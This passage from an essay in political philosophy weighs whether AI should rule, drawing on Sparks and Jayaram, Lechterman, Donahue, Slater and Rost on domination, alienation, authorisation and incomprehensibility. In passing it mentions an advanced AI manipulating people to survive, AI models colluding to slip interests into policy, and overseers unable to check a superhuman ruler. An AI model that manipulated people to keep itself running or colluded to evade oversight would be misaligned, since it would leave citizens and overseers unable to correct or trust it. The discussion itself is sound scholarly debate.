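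Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody should hand over power until developers have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the values they intend it to have, and expects that in 500 years we will either know whether they have solved it or be dead. But AI that had not killed us could still be a mediocre ruler, or a good one with a bias that nobody had noticed.

### Rule by something with no will

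Machines might be fairer than officials even if they were no more competent, because they take no bribes and hold no grudges. In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram develop this idea into an argument about freedom. Sparks is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, and Jayaram was working in bioethics at Johns Hopkins and Oxford.

They start from neo-republicanism, the view that freedom is the absence of domination. Philip Pettit, its leading defender, holds that a person is dominated when an agent can interfere with her choices intentionally and without adequate control. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. The rule of law protects citizens from such power by binding officials to public rules.

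But people have to apply the laws. A police officer may search someone on "reasonable suspicion", and because the phrase is vague, much depends on the officer's judgment. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if citizens can contest the decision, have good reason to trust the officer, share equal influence over the law, and can accept the reasons behind it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a person searched under these conditions is still subject to someone else's will. They add that the conditions are hard to meet, especially trust.

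They think automation would help in three ways. A machine has no will or intentions, so on Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to everybody, so people can predict its decisions and plan their lives. People also don't have to flatter it or worry about its mood.

Their argument covers administering, enforcing and adjudicating the law, in areas such as traffic fines, fraud detection, bail and immigration decisions. They leave making the law to elected representatives. Sætra's machine would form policy as well as carry it out, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to his proposal. Much of the benefit they describe comes from rules that somebody else has fixed in advance, and a machine that keeps devising new policies would give citizens less of that security.

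The claim that machines have no will is obviously true of a speed camera, but much less obviously true of the AIs that Bentham's Bulldog wants to put in charge. Those AIs would have stable preferences and act on their own moral conclusions, whether or not people agreed. If such an AI counts as an agent, then by Pettit's standard it could dominate us just as the kind master dominates the slave. A defender of AI rule therefore cannot easily claim both that the ruler has virtues of its own and that it is a mere instrument.

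### The people behind the machine

Sparks and Jayaram offer two replies to the objection that a machine without a will of its own can still carry out the will of its makers. First, they argue that even a self-interested lawmaker does less harm by fixing a general rule than by deciding each case as he pleases, because people can at least know what to expect. Second, they argue that automation can serve the public if it meets conditions like those Pettit sets for law: the people's representatives, or their appointees, must put the system in place; citizens must be able to contest its decisions; and it must give weight only to considerations that everyone can accept. They admit that a bank's lending algorithm would fail this test because it encodes the bankers' interests.

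The second reply is the better one, but it makes impartiality depend on who controls the machine. The last condition is also hard to check in a system nobody can interpret. And if citizens can appeal to a human official, humans regain some discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept this and suggest that appeals might go to another machine.

Sætra makes a similar concession when he treats a decision box from a profit-seeking company with more suspicion than one from God. The concession is large because private companies make the most capable AI systems, and a government that relied on one would depend on its supplier for every repair and update. Zheng and colleagues, who created the AI Economist, warned of a related danger, that somebody could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system". A minister who adjusted the system's formula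 to cut his friends' taxes, for example, could say that he was following the evidence instead of having to defend the decision as his own.

A machine can also favour one side without anyone intending it. In the second of their tax tests, Karten and colleagues told the language model to maximise a measure of welfare that gave more weight to people on low incomes. It set lower rates than the Saez formula in every bracket, which kept people working but redistributed less. The model could have had a political leaning, or it could have stopped searching too early. People on low incomes would lose out either way, and a citizen who saw only the final rates could not tell which explanation was right.

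Karten and colleagues also let simulated workers elect one of their own as planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. The same language model played all three workers. It was partial when given a job and an income to protect, as a human politician might be, so an AI ruler would not be fair simply because it is a machine.

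Bentham's Bulldog proposes two safeguards against a power grab. An international project could build the ruling AIs, or governments could require AIs from rival companies to agree before any plan went ahead, with outside investigators watching for collusion. The second safeguard would make it harder for one company to slip its own interests into policy, but it would do less about errors that the companies share. If they train their models on much the same text, the models may agree because they have all learned the same mistake.

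## Objections that remain even if AI governs better

Suppose that AI had overcome all these problems, so that it made better laws than any parliament and served nobody's private interests. In *The Perfect Politician*, Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, asks whether anything would still be wrong with letting it rule.

### Lechterman's algocrat

Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a machine that has analysed everything ever digitised and rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want, but it decides which of their preferences deserve any weight. This is a much stronger form of algocracy than Danaher's, in which officials may still make the final decision. The algocrat also has more power than the machine Sætra proposes, because it chooses the ends of policy as well as the means.

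Instrumentalists about democracy can object that today's AI is biased and easy to hack, or that a more advanced system might manipulate people to survive. But engineers might one day fix these faults, and Lechterman argues that a consistent instrumentalist would then have to regard handing power to AI as a moral obligation.

This follows only if the algocrat outperforms every alternative, including a parliament that takes its advice but keeps the final vote. An instrumentalist might prefer such a parliament as a precaution against disastrous mistakes, but the precaution is worthwhile only if parliament would stop more bad laws than good ones, which is unlikely if the algocrat is as competent as Lechterman's. Anyone who still rejects the algocrat must value democracy for something besides its results.

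Many non-instrumentalists value democracy as part of social equality. They hold that giving some people more power than others marks them as wiser or worthier. Lechterman doubts that this argument works against the algocrat, whose intellectual superiority would be real. The algocrat also would not live among us or collect privileges as a dictator does, so its power would not place any citizen above another.

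He seems right about rank, but people can lose standing even when no other person gains it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that blind deference to a superintelligent agent would undermine the social basis of self-respect, which depends on people seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. A citizen could lose this view of herself even if all her neighbours lost it too. But the algocrat might pay closer attention to her claims than any member of parliament does, so the damage is hard to predict.

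### Alienation from laws we did not make

Lechterman thinks the worry that remains is alienation. If laws did not come from our own agency, we might reasonably fail to see the society they created as ours, even if they served our interests perfectly. A man whose house had been furnished by a stranger exactly to his taste might like every chair and still feel that something was wrong.

Democracy also subjects people to laws they did not choose, which is a difficulty for the alienation argument. Estlund points out in a later paper that a right to be subject only to one's own will would also be a right against democracy. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why a citizen who loses a vote is better off than a subject of the algocrat. The natural answer is that she took part on equal terms and can try to win next time, which is a real difference but a smaller one for someone whose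 side has lost every election for thirty years. One reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argued that most people are already alienated from political power and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent ruler.

Lechterman leaves open how much alienation matters, and says that many people may accept it in return for much less injustice. He cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and above 75 per cent in China. The idea appeals to many people, but replacing some politicians is a much smaller change than obeying an algocrat, and respondents may simply have disliked the politicians they had.

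Sætra's citizens would have more reason to see the laws as their own, because they would choose society's goals. A couple who tell an architect what they want can call the finished house theirs, although they drew none of it. But they also see the plans and can send them back. Citizens who chose only fundamental values would not have this control over most laws. Its absence might hardly matter for traffic lights, where few people care about the method. It would matter much more for schools, where parents disagree about how to teach children as well as about what education is for.

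### Donahue on collective moral achievement

Sean Donahue, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, is more concerned with what a people could no longer accomplish under AI rule. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group of people. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy.

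Several objections to giving competent voters more power would not apply to AI rule. The demographic objection concerns which citizens gain power, and under AI rule no group of voters would gain any. Nobody would have to test voters' competence, so there would be no exam for a party to rig or pass mark for reasonable people to dispute. Complaints about bad results would not apply either, because AI is assumed here to govern better.

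Other objections are harder to dismiss. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether experts or the public should choose the values that guide AI. It distinguishes objections to the consequences of expert control from objections that such control imposes values on people or dominates them. Better policy answers only the objections about consequences. If Sparks and Jayaram are right that a machine has no will, it cannot dominate anyone, but it could still impose values. Estlund asks what makes an expert the boss, and the same question applies to an expert machine.

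Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and presents it as a new reason to value democracy. One way to reconstruct his reasoning is as follows.

1. It is valuable for a people to have the opportunity to achieve something morally as a people.
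2. A people can take credit for a moral achievement only if it played a real part in the decisions that led to it.
3. Epistocracy takes too many important decisions away from the people as a whole, and AI epistocracy takes them away from human beings altogether.
4. Epistocracy therefore denies a people an adequate opportunity for moral achievement, however good its decisions are.

The second premise is plausible. One country might abolish slavery after its citizens campaign for decades and finally vote to accept the losses, and another because a machine orders it and everyone obeys. The freed people would be equally free in both countries, but only the first country's citizens would have done something admirable together.

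The first premise is also plausible, but the same example shows that the opportunity may not justify the harm it allows. If the machine would have freed the slaves thirty years earlier, they had no reason to wait while their neighbours improved morally. Donahue's objection is strongest when the people who make a mistake are the ones who suffer from it, but in politics the victims are often a minority who opposed the decision or foreigners who had no vote.

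The third premise is more convincing when applied to machines than to human experts. Americans take pride in the moon landings, although most had no part in the engineering, and a people might likewise take credit for what its best-informed citizens decide. It could hardly take the same credit for a machine's decisions, though it might be proud of having built the machine.

Sætra's design does better against this objection than against the worry about alienation. Many of the moral achievements that nations celebrate, such as giving women the vote, were changes in fundamental values, and Sætra leaves decisions about fundamental values to the public. Citizens who decided to put the health of the poor ahead of their own incomes, and kept to the decision when their taxes rose, would have achieved something together. Voting for "fairness" in general takes little virtue, so citizens would have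 less chance of such an achievement if the goals were too vague for them to know what they would have to give up.

### Slater's Landru and the need for authorisation

Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, approaches AI rule through lottocracy, a system that chooses lawmakers by lottery. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) starts from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal for assemblies that each handle a single policy area and have about 300 randomly selected members. Members would serve for three years, so rich interests would gain little by buying their support. Guerrero argues that such assemblies could govern better than elected politicians and respond better to public opinion.

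Slater then imagines Landru, an AI named after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru uses surveys and social media to learn what the public wants and proposes policies that nearly everyone considers superior. Politicians begin to copy its proposals. When one of them ignores its advice and things go badly, the outraged public votes in a referendum to let Landru make every policy decision from then on.

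Landru can consult everyone instead of 300 people, and it can change a policy the day opinion changes. So if only responsiveness and good government mattered in choosing a system, we should let Landru legislate. Slater thinks this conclusion shows that something else matters too. He acknowledges that Guerrero never claimed those two things were all that mattered.

The missing element is authorisation. Slater compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer may feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had given the assistant general permission to make important decisions, she could not complain that she had been wronged, but she still would not have made the decisions herself. Slater explains this through autonomy. He follows the philosopher Ben Colburn in understanding autonomy as deciding what is valuable and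 living by that decision in a way that makes one responsible for one's life. He assumes that a similar account applies to groups, so an autonomous public must be responsible for the direction its society takes.

He draws two requirements from this. The public must authorise decisions regularly, because autonomy belongs to a whole life and one free choice long ago does not secure it. The public must also know enough about the policies, and the reasons for them, to be answerable for the consequences. Not every citizen has to understand the reasons directly, since some can explain them to others.

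Slater considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He does not specify how often people must vote, but he requires more than an occasional say, and a vote once in a generation hardly provides that. Many citizens would live for decades under a system they had never had a chance to reject. Sætra's citizens would have a continuing say over goals, which is a considerable improvement, but Slater's argument suggests that they should also have a say over at least the more important policies.

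More frequent approval votes would help only if people could realistically vote no. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that the authorisation of a superintelligent agent would become unconditional, because nobody would be qualified to resist its judgement. This goes slightly too far, since voters might admit that the machine was wiser and still prefer to govern themselves, although they could do so only if some people still knew how to govern.

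Slater's stress on voting also raises a problem for him. He accepts that people authorise laws when they elect representatives, who then use their own discretion. According to Lechterman, a chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. If citizens elected a far more capable Alisa every four years, they would seem to authorise its laws as much as they authorise a human president's. Slater's best answer is that a president can explain her decisions. The demand for reasons is therefore a stronger objection to AI rule than the demand for votes, and an AI that could explain itself might satisfy both. Slater accepts this and says AI could write legislation if the public could see its reasons and had some say over the result.

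Sætra's magical decision box could not meet this standard, because nobody can discover its reasons. A defender could reply that citizens could authorise the box on the strength of its record, just as patients consent to general anaesthesia although scientists do not fully understand how it works. But citizens would be agreeing to whatever the box decided next without knowing why, whereas a patient agrees to one operation after a doctor has told her why she needs it and what could go wrong.

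Citizens could vote on each policy an opaque AI proposed, after human experts had looked for reasons to support it. This would restore informed authorisation, but voters would tend to reject policies whose merits no human could see, and those may be the policies a society would want the AI for.

### Rulers whose reasons we cannot follow

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to understand a machine. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he uses "opacity" for cases where researchers only lack the right tools, and "incomprehensibility" for cases where the machine reasons in ways that no human mind could follow, even with full access to every step. He argues that only incomprehensibility creates a lasting problem of legitimacy.

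He claims that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and those of the people they rule. One of his main examples is public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's requirement that governments justify the use of political power in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. A judge's 200-page opinion can pass this test because a diligent reader could follow it, but citizens cannot accept or reject a justification they cannot understand. Pettit's theory of freedom has a similar problem, since it requires citizens to be able to contest what their rulers do.

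Rost tests a more modest arrangement than Sætra's, in which a superintelligent AI has authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must renew its mandate periodically, and Rost assumes that it is trying to do its job. He still finds lasting failures on four of his six criteria. Better institutions might fix two of them, the danger of relying on a single system and the difficulty of keeping it within its limits. He says the other two, failures of public reason and non-domination, require new political theory.

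Sætra assumes that AI is better only in certain areas, so the difficulty of keeping it within limits matters for his argument. Rost observes that a legislature that sees an AI succeed in one area has good reason to give it another. Each transfer may be democratic, but after enough of them the legislature would have little left to decide.

Rost also compares the AI with a central bank. The bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else when her term ends. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a far more capable AI, the checks would tend to fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves.

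His argument about public reason is weaker. Rawls asks for reasons that citizens can accept, and these don't have to describe how the ruler reached its decision. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. A superintelligent AI might likewise find a policy by a method nobody could follow, then defend it with evidence that citizens understand. Public reason would then be possible, but such an AI could also argue persuasively for a bad policy, so citizens would need some independent way to check what it told them.

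Rost considers the objection that his result is circular, because he takes his criteria from theories designed for human governments and applies them to something that exceeds all humans by definition. He answers that the criteria produce mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them to produce failure. This shows that they can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a superhuman one. His better answer is that some of the failures may reveal the limits of the theories as much as a fault in AI rule. On that reading, he has shown that these theories cannot justify such a ruler, which is weaker than showing that nothing could.

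The most promising alternative he finds is the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens could then judge an AI by its record without understanding how it thinks, which would suit the magical decision box. But Rost argues that people need measures of success to judge that record, and that a vastly superior AI may be the only one able to tell whether those measures capture what people care about, in which case people would have to trust the AI in order to test it. The problem is much worse for a goal such as a good education than for reducing road deaths, which anyone can count.

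### Whether more justice could make up for the loss

Defenders of AI rule can admit that people would lose something but argue that they would gain more. A mother whose child died because of a bad health policy would get little comfort from knowing the voters had authorised it. Brennan argues similarly in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, calling restricted suffrage the lesser injustice. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that it would be hard to justify not using AI that distributed benefits and risks better than human institutions do, as long as everyone affected had good reason to accept its outputs.

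This is the strongest reply, and it is hard to reject completely. If AI rule would end famine and human government would not, few people would put making their own laws first. But the reply assumes that we can weigh self-government against other goods, which Estlund's test of acceptability to qualified points of view does not allow. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* attaches a condition with a similar effect. Defenders must still show that people have good reason to accept the AI's decisions, which Slater and Rost doubt.

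The reply also assumes that people cannot get most of the gains in a way with fewer drawbacks. If a parliament with an AI adviser would achieve nine-tenths of the improvement, only the remaining tenth would count in favour of giving the AI the final word. The case for AI rule is therefore strongest where elected politicians would keep rejecting good advice, for example because the benefits would arrive after the next election, and weaker where they have merely lacked such advice.

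Even if the exchange were worthwhile, somebody would have to be entitled to make it. Citizens who voted for AI rule could perhaps fairly give up some of their own power, but their grandchildren would not have agreed to anything. A handover that later generations could reverse would be much easier to defend to them, but each generation would have to train people who could govern without the AI, and let them practise on decisions that the AI would have made better.
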